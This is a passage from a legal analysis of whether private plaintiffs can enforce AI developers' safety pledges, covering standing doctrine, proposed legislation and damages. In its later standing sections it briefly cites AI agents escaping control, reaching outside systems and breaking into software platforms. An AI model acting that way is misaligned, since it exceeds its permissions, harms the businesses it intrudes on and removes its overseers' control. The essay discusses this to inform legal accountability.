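A state legislature can avoid Article III by creating a right for its own courts to enforce. Illinois did this with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without that consent. His mother did not claim that anyone had misused it. The act allows any "aggrieved" person to sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation alone made the boy aggrieved, because making people wait for a further injury would defeat the act's preventive purpose.

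The same argument applies to a safety pledge, probably with more force, because a pandemic is much worse than a stolen fingerprint. The main difference is that Six Flags took a particular boy's fingerprint, while a developer that leaves out a safeguard against biological weapons has done nothing to any particular resident. A legislature would therefore have to say who counts as aggrieved.

*Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020) suggests how a federal court would treat such a right. Christine Bryant had used her fingerprint to buy food from a vending machine at work. The Seventh Circuit held that the company injured her by taking her fingerprint without informed consent, but not by failing to publish its policy for storing fingerprints, because it owed that duty to the public at large. A duty to publish a safety framework looks much more like the duty to publish a storage policy than the duty to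 get consent. A claim that a company breached it would probably have to stay in state court, which may suit the plaintiff.

### The employees whom SB 53 already lets sue

SB 53 contains one private right to sue. According to the law firm Steptoe, it belongs to whistleblowers whom a developer punishes for reporting a danger or tries to stop from reporting one. These employees can seek an injunction, legal fees and, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), damages.

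An employee fired for reporting a developer would have little trouble with standing, because she has lost wages. The law also makes her case easier to prove. Under the draft analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), she had to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The developer then needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge could reinstate her temporarily if there was reasonable cause to believe the developer had broken the law. The judge also had to consider whether her treatment would discourage other employees from speaking up.

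An employee who sues over her dismissal can do so before any catastrophe occurs. To win, she may have to explain what she reported and why she believed it. Her lawyers can demand internal documents on both points, so the case could expose a skipped test that outsiders would never have found.

But the protection leaves out many people who might notice a breach. According to Latham & Watkins, the law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a disabled safeguard may not qualify, and neither would an outside tester, although the July 2025 draft had protected firms that a developer hires to assess its risks. The engineer could still use an older California law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation. Experts who advised California on AI policy had warned that a company might break no law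 by releasing a model against its own safety policy, but SB 53 has closed much of that gap, which makes the older law more useful.

The law also protects reports to managers and public authorities rather than to newspapers. If the employee reports a breach to the Attorney General, who does nothing, and the developer does not retaliate against her, she has no claim. If it does retaliate and she sues, the judge can reinstate her but has no obvious power to restore the safeguard, and the developer may offer her a generous settlement before any documents become public.

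### What legislators have proposed

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let private parties sue AI developers, but those that concern dangerous models would allow suits only after harm. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. It would let "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, and such harm requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. If an attack killed 99 people, their relatives could not sue under the bill unless the developer's models caused another death within twelve months or the attack qualified in some other way. The bill mentions injunctions only for the attorney general.

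The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". Strict liability would help, particularly because victims would no longer have to prove negligence from documents they cannot see. But the incentive is weaker for a developer that could not pay the damages. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims.

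Members of Congress have taken a similar approach. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would let private parties and attorneys general sue over harms caused by unreasonably dangerous or defective AI products, CFO Dive reported. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for "those harmed" by AI to seek damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 comes closer to letting people sue without proving harm. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that chatbot users could claim $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, when a company violates the bill's privacy rules. Landes describes these users as "harmed", but a lawyer he quotes says they would not have to prove any harm. The privacy rules cover matters such as selling people's conversations, whereas the bill's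 separate rule on dangerous chatbots requires an injury to a user.

The bills that impose safety duties on frontier developers leave enforcement to officials. Illinois SB 315 has no private right of action, as Legal Examiner notes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general seek penalties and injunctions. Each day of a violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A year without the safeguard could cost the hypothetical developer up to $365 million, which would make private enforcement less necessary if officials sued. A draft bill from Anthropic would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

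So none of these proposals would let a private party enforce a frontier safety duty before harm. One of the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislatures considered in 2025 may contain such a right, but it has not become a model for the others. The FRONTIER Act could also stop states from creating one. It would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name SB 53 as one of the laws they have in mind.

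Even whistleblowers' rights are uncertain at the federal level. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included protection for employees who reported dangers, but the FRONTIER Act "contains not one word of it", according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect her job. Anthropic's draft does include whistleblower protections.

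By contrast, Illinois SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would reward developers for publishing pledges, but the people those pledges were meant to protect would lose most of their claims both before and after a catastrophe.

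### The case against private enforcers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen argue that lawyers who profit from penalties will enforce a law badly. They work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies, but their examples deserve an answer. Before California voters tightened the state's consumer law in 2004, lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate". One woman filed more than 600 disability lawsuits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 robocall cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before.

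Goldberg and Hansen's main warning comes from Illinois, where nine biometric privacy cases were filed in the year before *Rosenbach* and 134 in the year after. White Castle, a hamburger chain, faced a possible $17 billion in damages because its employees had scanned their fingerprints at work. Goldberg and Hansen say the average class-action plaintiff received $506, while the lawyers received $11.5 million.

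Opponents of private suits think public officials are better at enforcement because they investigate before they sue and can give an honest company time to fix a mistake. California's Attorney General said in 2021 that 75% of the companies notified of alleged violations of the state's privacy law had come into compliance. Opponents think private lawyers should only seek compensation for people who have been hurt. They also fear that the cost of lawsuits would push customers towards cheaper and less safe foreign AI.

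Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. The $506 appears to be one person's payment, while the $11.5 million is the lawyers' fee for a whole case, so comparing them does not show how the money was divided. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, and in 2024 Illinois changed its law so that repeated scans of the same person's finger count as one violation. Many of the abusive cases targeted small businesses that could not afford to defend themselves. Frontier safety laws cover a handful of companies, which can pay for excellent lawyers and are much less likely to settle a hopeless claim.

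But a lawyer paid from penalties would still choose cases by the size of the payout. She might choose to sue a developer with 100 million users over a late report rather than a smaller developer that had left out its safeguard against biological weapons. A group that wanted to stop AI development altogether might sue over every late report to cause delay.

Goldberg and Hansen would also limit what officials can penalize. They write that using AI should not lead to financial penalties unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific, identifiable harm. Applied to frontier models, that rule would remove SB 53's penalties for developers that break their own frameworks, along with any private right to sue. Their position is therefore closer to the first view than to the third.

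### Notice periods, fees and caps

A statute can remove much of the incentive for abusive suits by sending penalties to the government instead of the plaintiff, as the Clean Water Act does. The plaintiff's lawyers would then earn only what the judge considers a reasonable fee for their hours. Most plaintiffs would probably be nonprofits with donors, because a commercial firm could earn more elsewhere. The judge could also make a plaintiff pay the developer's legal fees if the claim was baseless.

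A notice period addresses the complaint that private lawyers sue first and investigate later. It gives the developer time to restore the safeguard and the attorney general time to take over the case. But 60 days is far too long for a case like Google's alleged seven-day release. For urgent cases, federal hazardous waste law lets citizens sue over some violations as soon as they give notice. An AI statute could do the same for a missing safeguard and keep the full 60 days for late paperwork.

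A cap on awards protects a developer from a ruinous payout over a technicality, but a low cap makes breaking the pledge profitable. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and plaintiffs discover one breach in four. The developer saves money by omitting the safeguard unless it expects to pay at least $20 million when caught. California's employment law has a more careful cap that excludes the worst offenders. Since 2024, an employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving notice generally pays at most 15% of the usual penalty.

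The statute could also let the attorney general dismiss a private suit, as the federal government can under the False Claims Act. This would partly address the Supreme Court's concern that private plaintiffs are accountable to no one. It would return some control to the official whose inaction prompted the statute, but that official would have to stop a lawsuit openly, which is politically harder than never starting one.

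### Whether developers would promise less

These rules make private lawsuits more reasonable but do little about the worry that developers would respond by weakening or withdrawing their pledges. Suppose that one developer promises a safeguard and leaves it out for a month, while another never promises or installs it. If a statute enforces only voluntary pledges, only the first developer is liable, even though the second is more dangerous. A company's lawyers might therefore replace "we will not release the model without this safeguard" with "we will consider appropriate safeguards", or advise the company not to run a test whose result could end up in court. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses "perverse incentives for evidence production and transparency" among the problems of AI liability.

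The size of this effect is hard to predict because developers weaken their pledges anyway. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause even though private parties had no special right to enforce it. Some pledges also attract cautious business customers, who would notice if the wording became useless.

Fear of lawsuits also discouraged companies from publishing forecasts, which is partly why Congress protected them in 1995 from some investor lawsuits over predictions that turned out wrong. A similar protection would not work well for safety pledges. Most pledges are statements about what a developer will do in the future, so it would cover the promises that the fourth view wants to enforce.

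A legal duty to publish a framework is a better answer, since a developer cannot withdraw a framework that the law requires. This duty is already common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds it in state laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But developers can meet the duty with a vague document, and they can usually revise it. The Great American AI Act draft would have given them 30 days to publish a material change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

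The FRONTIER Act would go further by having officials set minimum requirements for every framework. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework, and the developer would have to publish a summary of the auditor's findings. A private plaintiff could then use the summary to tell whether a breach had occurred, without having to guess.

A legislature that wanted both private enforcement and ambitious pledges could let private parties sue over the required minimum and over false statements about current safeguards. It could leave promises that go further to contract and consumer law. A developer would then face no additional private lawsuits for promising more than its rivals, as long as it told the truth about what it was doing. But private plaintiffs could enforce only as much safety as the minimum required, and the officials who wrote that minimum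 might be the same ones whose caution made private lawsuits seem necessary.

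## Whether a raised risk of catastrophe counts as an injury

A new statute can let a bystander sue over a missing safeguard, but in federal court she still needs an injury of her own. If she has bought nothing from the developer and none of the model's output has reached her, the only injury she can claim is the risk itself. Some courts have accepted a risk as an injury, but mostly when it was larger or easier to measure than the one in the hypothetical example.

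### How likely a future harm must be

The Supreme Court has used two phrases to describe how likely a future harm must be. In *Clapper*, the surveillance case, it required a harm that was "certainly impending". In footnote 5, it admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, particularly when the risk led people to spend a reasonable amount of money to avoid the harm. The Court did not say whether the phrases differ in meaning, because it thought the *Clapper* plaintiffs would fail either way.

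A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court said that a plaintiff could rely on either one. An anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements before anyone prosecuted it. All nine justices let the group sue. An Ohio election panel had already found probable cause that the group had broken the law, and the group planned to make similar accusations again.

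The choice between "substantial risk" and "certainly impending" matters for harms that are likely but far from sure. A homeowner with a 40% chance of a flood next winter faces a substantial risk, but few people would call the flood certainly impending. The choice makes no difference for the resident in the invented example, whose added chance of dying is 1 in 30 million.

Judges also disagree about how much risk is substantial. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit let customers of Neiman Marcus, a department store, sue after hackers exposed about 350,000 card numbers, although the store knew of fraud on only 9,200 of them. The Fourth Circuit demanded far more in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025). Hackers had taken the driver's license numbers of nearly 3 million people from an insurer, and four of them sued.

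Richardson treated the two phrases as one test, because the Supreme Court has recently done so and prefers "substantial risk". But he also had to follow an earlier Fourth Circuit decision, which found that a 33% chance of identity theft fell well short of substantial. None of the four could sue over the fraud they feared. Two of them could still claim damages because they had already found their numbers on the dark web. The court compared that exposure to the publication of private facts.

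If a court applied the 33% figure to the resident, her risk would have to be about ten million times larger to count as an injury.

### Ten deaths from a pesticide

The closest precedent to the invented example concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let farmers keep using some of it after a treaty deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thought the exemption was too generous, and its expert predicted that it would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

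In March 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Randolph took the ten deaths that an expert's model predicted over 145 years and divided them among 293 million Americans, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of dying per year. An expert for the pesticide industry calculated that even if all of NRDC's roughly 490,000 members were otherwise immortal, the first death among them would take about 12,000 years.

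Over 145 years, 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer among 293 million Americans come to a chance of about 1 in 146,500 for each person. Dividing by the number of years gave an annual chance of about 1 in 21 million, which made the danger look 145 times smaller. This seems to have confused the court, since Randolph gave the annual figure in a footnote as the chance over the whole 145 years.

The EPA's own expert then told the court that it made more sense to express the risk over a lifetime. In August the court withdrew its decision and, in a second *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph 2006), held that NRDC had standing. The industry put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the exemption at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA at 1 in 129,000. On those figures, two to four NRDC members would get cancer. Randolph expressed no opinion on whether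 courts should use numbers at all, and NRDC later lost for other reasons.

The invented breach has the same expected death toll, in a country of about the same size. But the August decision rested on the cancers, which were about 200 times as numerous as the deaths, so it does not establish that a 1-in-30-million chance of dying is enough. Measuring the risk over a lifetime would not help the resident much either, because the developer left the safeguard out for only a year. If the developer left it out for fifty years, her total added risk would be about 1 in 600,000, a third of the risk that satisfied the court, although the harm would be death rather than a survivable cancer.

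### The tire-pressure case

The same appeals court soon became stricter. Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing five AI developers in California, complained that a federal rule on tire-pressure warning lights was too weak and would let some drivers die. Judge Kavanaugh's opinion in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007) required the group to show both that the rule substantially increased its members' risk and that their total risk, including that increase, was substantial.

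A missing safeguard could meet the first requirement and still fail the second. If it made an engineered pandemic ten times more likely, the increase would be large, but a resident's chance of dying in one might still be tiny.

Kavanaugh wrote that he would have dismissed the case at once if only the Supreme Court's decisions had bound him. But his own court's precedents, including the methyl bromide decision, required him to let Public Citizen submit evidence. Its statistician estimated that the weak rule added between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000 to each member's lifetime chance of dying. Even the lower figure was more than twice the cancer risk that had been enough to give NRDC standing.

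Public Citizen lost anyway because the D.C. Circuit did not trust its statistician's estimate (*Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2008). The court found that he had included recalled tires, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would have switched on the warning light earlier, but ignored the 39% in which it would have switched on later. For a separate complaint about a 20-minute delay before the light came on, he had assumed that people with short commutes never take longer trips. The court did not decide whether a correctly calculated risk of the same size would have been enough for standing.

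A statistician working for the plaintiff in an AI case would have a harder job than one in a tire case, because police and insurers record thousands of tire failures, but nobody has records of pandemics that an AI model helped to cause. The statistician would have to estimate how many people want to build a biological weapon, how much the model helps them, how many of them the safeguard would have stopped, and how many people an attack would kill. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest answer would be 100 million times the lowest, and the developer's lawyers would need to discredit only one estimate to undermine the result.

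### Why adding up the members does not help

The resident's claim is difficult partly because courts consider the risk to each person separately. If the same ten expected deaths fell on twenty workers in a single building, each with an even chance of dying, any court would hear their claim. When the ten deaths are spread over 300 million people, nobody's share of the risk is large enough to count as an injury. A developer is therefore safer from a lawsuit when the same number of expected deaths is spread over more people.

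NRDC addressed this problem by adding its members' risks together, but the Supreme Court has since made it doubtful that a large association can do so. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), conservation groups challenged a rule that let officials approve small timber sales without public comment. The majority required the groups to identify a particular member with plans to visit a particular place. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that groups with hundreds of thousands of forest-loving members were practically certain to have someone affected by an unlawful sale. Lower courts and scholars have disagreed about how *Summers* affected the NRDC decision. Mank (2011) wrote in his article *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* that his own view had "changed somewhat" since his previous article on the subject.

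Kavanaugh had already rejected the same kind of addition in the tire case. In his view, 130,000 remote claims were no better than one. A practical reason for this is that almost every agency or company decision changes somebody's risk slightly, so an association with enough members could challenge nearly all of them.

An AI plaintiff would have a further problem even if courts let it add its members' risks together. An association with 500,000 members would expect about 0.017 deaths among them (500,000 ÷ 30,000,000) from the hypothetical breach, whereas NRDC expected two to four cancers among its members. Skin cancers mostly occur independently, so that expectation meant a chance of roughly 86% to 98% that at least one member would become ill, though nobody could yet say who.

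Deaths from a catastrophe all happen in the same event. The invented event would kill one resident in 3,000, including about 167 of the association's members, but if it does not happen, no member dies. So the chance that any member dies is 1 in 10,000, not 1.7%. Recruiting more members barely changes this. Even if the association included the whole population, with ten expected deaths, the chance that any member dies would still be 1 in 10,000.

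A court could take account of this only by considering how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The D.C. Circuit gave some support for this approach in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman*, a 1996 case about forest fires, when it said that a more drastic injury needs a smaller increase in probability to establish standing. Richardson mentioned the idea in a footnote in 2025 but took no position on it.

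Even this approach might not help the resident much. The worst outcome for her is her own death, and it is no worse for her if 99,999 other people die too. A court that weighed the severity of her injury would still ignore nearly all of the danger. To count the rest, it would have to let her sue on behalf of everybody else, which the rule against generalized grievances is meant to prevent.

If the 1-in-10,000 event would kill everyone rather than only 100,000 people, each resident's added chance of dying is also 1 in 10,000, which is twenty times the cancer risk in the NRDC case. Claims about human extinction are therefore the strongest when risk is measured per person, although they are the hardest to support with evidence.

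### The lawsuit over the end of the world

In 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, brought a claim of that kind in Hawaii. They feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border, would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. They sued several American agencies and CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, to stop it from operating (Gillmor, 2008, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*). Judge Gillmor dismissed the case because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, as Scientific American reported in *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

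On standing, the government argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him, according to Tan in the Michigan Telecommunications and Technology Law Review. Taken literally, this would mean that a danger no longer counts as anyone's injury once it is big enough. But each person killed in such a catastrophe would still be harmed, and the Supreme Court has accepted that an injury can be personal even when many people share it.

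The Ninth Circuit did not adopt the argument in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It required a "credible threat of harm" and held that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". It did not discuss how likely those consequences were, or whether a tiny chance of destroying the Earth might be enough. It also held that an order against the American agencies would achieve nothing, because CERN controlled the collider and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The three-page decision is not a precedent.

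*Sancho* is therefore a weak authority on AI, though a developer's lawyer will cite it. Physicists had good reason to think the collider was safe, since cosmic rays have produced similar collisions in nature for billions of years. A group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, complained that Wagner's side had misrepresented their views as support, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for them. Nobody has comparable evidence that a frontier model without its safeguards is harmless, and the developers themselves publish frameworks for preventing catastrophes. A plaintiff in an AI case can also sue the company that runs the model, whereas Wagner in effect could not sue the collider's operator.

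The case mainly shows the difficulty a court faces when experts disagree. Suppose one expert testifies that a missing safeguard adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, and another testifies that it adds nothing. A judge would have no better basis for choosing the midpoint than for accepting either estimate. If she calls the danger speculative, she avoids choosing a number but still decides the dispute in the developer's favor.

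### Who should decide how much risk is enough

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (2024), an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that judges should stop asking how likely an injury must be and instead ask which institution should decide whether the likelihood is sufficient, because Article III sets no minimum probability and judges are not good at estimating probabilities at the start of a lawsuit. Under this approach, the legislature would often decide.

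The probability also depends on how one describes the injury. After a company leaks a person's data, the chance of identity theft may be small, but if the injury is wrongful exposure to that danger, it has already happened. On the article's account, courts should usually take the description from the law the plaintiff is suing under. Remaining doubts about timing would then belong to ripeness, a separate doctrine that covers whether a court can sensibly decide the dispute now and how much hardship waiting would cause the parties. Doubts about whether an order is needed would belong to the rules on injunctions.

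This would help someone who sues over a broken safety pledge. *Clapper* would be much less of an obstacle, because *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* confines it to plaintiffs who cannot tell whether the challenged conduct affects them at all. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* did not know whether anyone was listening to their calls, whereas the resident knows that the developer has released a model without its safeguard in the country where she lives. Ripeness would also favor her, because a judge can decide today whether the safeguard is missing, and she may be dead by the time the harm is certain.

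Kavanaugh had answered much of this in 2007, when he gave three reasons why a raised risk is not an injury in itself. He thought that a risk is abstract, that it falls on everyone equally and so is personal to nobody, and that counting it as an injury would make the imminence requirement pointless, because a plaintiff could describe any possible future harm as a present risk.

The first reason is not very convincing. People pay for smoke alarms and life insurance, so they treat risk as real. The second has some force against the resident, but much less against a plaintiff who is in more danger than other people. The third is harder to answer. If a legislature can turn any danger into an injury by calling it one, it can let anyone sue over anything. The Supreme Court refused to allow that in *TransUnion*, in a majority opinion by Kavanaugh, who was by then a justice.

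*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* accepts that the Constitution sets some limits on what Congress can treat as an injury, and presents its approach as consistent with *TransUnion*. But whether the approach helps a bystander depends on the law she sues under, and existing law rarely treats exposure to danger as a wrong in itself. Neither negligence law nor SB 53 gives her a claim before harm occurs, so the approach would do little for her today. It would help her a lot if a legislature gave residents a right not to be exposed to a model without a required safeguard, though the current Supreme Court might well adopt the view Kavanaugh took in 2007.

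### How European courts have handled the question

In one German case, the court decided the question of probability at the end. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the climate has warmed. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, because he estimated that RWE had produced that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. German law lets owners demand that interference with their property be stopped, or prevented if it has not happened yet.

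The Higher Regional Court in Hamm let the claim proceed even though the flood had not happened, Peru is far away and other companies also emit greenhouse gases. It appointed experts, and judges travelled to Huaraz to see the lake. In May 2025, it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for precautions against such a flood. But Lliuya lost because the experts had put the chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which the court considered too low.

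A one percent risk over 30 years is about 1 in 3,000 a year. The resident's risk in the invented example is 10,000 times smaller, although she would lose her life, while Lliuya might have had a few centimeters of water in his house. A German court would probably reject her claim too. Lliuya did receive a ruling on the evidence, though, and the next plaintiff knows roughly what he has to prove. But the case took almost ten years, which would be too slow to help against a model that its developer will replace within months.

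The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach to large groups in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 others argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes dangerous heatwaves more common. An individual can bring such a case only if she counts as a victim, which the court said requires a particularly intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for individual protection. It held that the four women did not qualify.

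But the court let the association sue. The association had to be lawfully established, have the defense of the affected people's rights among its purposes, and be able to represent them properly. It did not have to show that any member counted as a victim. An American court would require at least one member who could have sued alone. Under the European rule, the association doesn't need to find one person with a large enough share of the danger, because it speaks for everyone who shares it.

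The judgment has two limits as a precedent for AI cases. The court hears cases only against states, so an association could complain that its government had failed to regulate developers but could not sue a developer for breaking its pledge. The court also based its rule on special features of climate change, such as the burden on future generations. A lawyer could argue that AI catastrophes share some of those features, but the scientific consensus that supported the Swiss women's case does not yet exist for AI.

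### Money already spent on precautions

A plaintiff who has already spent money because of a danger may not have to rely on the danger alone to show injury. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Department of Agriculture had allowed unrestricted planting of alfalfa that Monsanto engineered to survive a weedkiller. Farmers who grew ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into their crops. The Supreme Court held that they had standing even if their crops were never contaminated, because they would have to test the crops and guard against contamination to keep customers who wanted unmodified alfalfa.

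The *Clapper* plaintiffs had spent money on precautions too, but the Court did not count it because the danger they faced was less real than the farmers'. The farmers' evidence showed that the bees could fly at least two to ten miles and that many seed farms were within that distance of each other. Precautions count only when the risk behind them is substantial. A plaintiff cannot create standing by buying protection against something very unlikely, so the resident would not gain it by stocking her basement with masks.

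A company that AI agents might break into is more like the farmers. Suppose a business hosts other people's software, a developer's agents have repeatedly reached outside systems during testing, and the business pays a security firm to check its systems for them. Customers may demand the checks, as the alfalfa buyers did. The business can then show that the risk has already cost it money. The farmers could also use the bees' range to show that they in particular were at risk. Agents can reach any computer on the internet, so the business would need other evidence, such as a record of which kinds of system the agents have attacked.

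### What evidence could make the danger specific

A defendant's own documents can make a feared harm much harder to dismiss as speculation. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), a man who ate beef challenged a federal policy that let people eat cattle too sick to stand, because he feared catching the human form of mad cow disease. Inspectors had never found mad cow disease in an American cow. The Second Circuit let him sue, partly because the government's own studies and statements supported key parts of his case. A dissenting judge compared him to someone suing NASA for doing too little about meteorites. Officials announced the first infected cow in the United States one week after the decision.

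A developer's finding that its model has crossed a danger threshold could help the plaintiff in a similar way. When OpenAI concludes that a model gives amateurs meaningful help with biological weapons, it cannot easily argue that this ability is imaginary. The finding would settle one of the four estimates that the AI plaintiff's statistician needs. It would not show how many people want to use such a weapon, or why they would use it near this plaintiff. An internal document that estimated the extra danger from leaving out the safeguard would help the plaintiff more.

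Records of past escapes, such as OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, also help because a court can count the escapes. Hugging Face has certainly suffered an injury, but to ask a federal court for an order about future conduct, it would need to show that another attack was likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had put a man in a chokehold after a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again.

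Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's agents break into one of ten large software platforms about three times a year, and that each platform is equally likely to be the target. Each platform then has about a 26% chance of at least one break-in in the coming year. That is millions of times the resident's risk, and many judges would consider it substantial. It might still be too low in the Fourth Circuit if the court extended its 33% figure from stolen data to break-ins by AI agents.

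No amount of evidence would give the resident odds like these in a case about a safeguard against biological weapons, because evidence can persuade a judge that the danger is real but doesn't change her share of it. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the safeguard's absence would have to raise the chance of an attack by 1.5 percentage points, 150 times the figure in the invented example, before her risk reached the 1 in 200,000 that was enough for NRDC. A developer whose own documents contained a figure that high would struggle to justify releasing the model, in or out of court.

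## How to measure damages for lost safety

A plaintiff who has standing and wants money must also show how much she is owed. Courts normally try to put her in the position she would have been in if the defendant had done nothing wrong. The resident in the invented example is already in that position, because the year has ended, she is alive, and she has paid no medical bills. Damages measured this way would therefore be zero, although the developer exposed her to a real danger.

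### What the missing safeguard cost

Economists can put a price on a danger before it causes harm by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million.

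At an assumed $10 million per life, the ten expected deaths from the invented breach come to $100 million, or about 33 cents for each of the 300 million residents. If the event happens, the 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, which is more than 400 years of the developer's subscription income. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, puts the possible damage from AI-enabled bioterrorism and similar catastrophes on a similar scale, in the hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

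The number of deaths, their probability and the value of a life are all assumptions, and the $100 million changes in proportion to each. Probability matters most because it is the least certain. If leaving out the safeguard adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of the event, the expected loss is $1 billion. If it adds 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million, and a safeguard that costs $5 million is not worth buying. Using the Department of Transportation's figure for the value of a life would raise the $100 million only to $132 million.

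Courts usually base wrongful death awards on lost earnings, support and companionship, so they would not use these figures to compensate the families of people who died. Before anyone dies, no ordinary rule of damages entitles the resident to her 33 cents.

### What a customer can claim under a contract

A customer with a contract can claim the value of the performance she was promised. Courts measure that value either by what the performance would cost or by how much its absence lowers the market value of what she has, and the two measures can give very different results. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), an Oklahoma couple let a company mine their farm on condition that it restore the land afterward, which it failed to do. The work would have cost about $29,000 but would have made the farm worth only $300 more, and the court awarded $300. An AI developer would argue for the same measure,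 on the grounds that its safeguard may cost $5 million but a bank's access to the model is worth about the same without it.

English judges found a compromise in *Ruxley Electronics v. Forsyth* (1995). Stephen Forsyth had ordered a swimming pool with a deep end of 7 feet 6 inches because he wanted to feel safe when he dived. The builders made it nine inches too shallow. Rebuilding it would have cost more than £21,000, but the pool was worth no less and was still safe for diving. Forsyth received £2,500 for his disappointment. The award is close to compensation for lost peace of mind, which American courts rarely grant for breach of a commercial contract.

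A business customer may do better by claiming the money it spent because it relied on the pledge. Suppose a bank spends $400,000 connecting the model to its systems and abandons the project when it learns that the safeguard is missing. It can claim the $400,000, less the value of anything it can reuse. The developer can reduce the award by proving the project would have lost money anyway. If the bank keeps using the model, it will struggle to show it wasted the money, but it may recover the reasonable cost of a substitute safeguard. Ordinary subscribers have usually spent nothing beyond the subscription.

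The parties can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on a sum in advance, such as a 5% refund for each month without the safeguard. But courts will not enforce a sum they regard as a penalty, so a $1 billion charge for one missed test would probably fail. In California, an agreed sum in a business contract is valid unless the developer shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The difficulty of valuing safety helps the bank, because these clauses are most useful when a loss is hard to prove.

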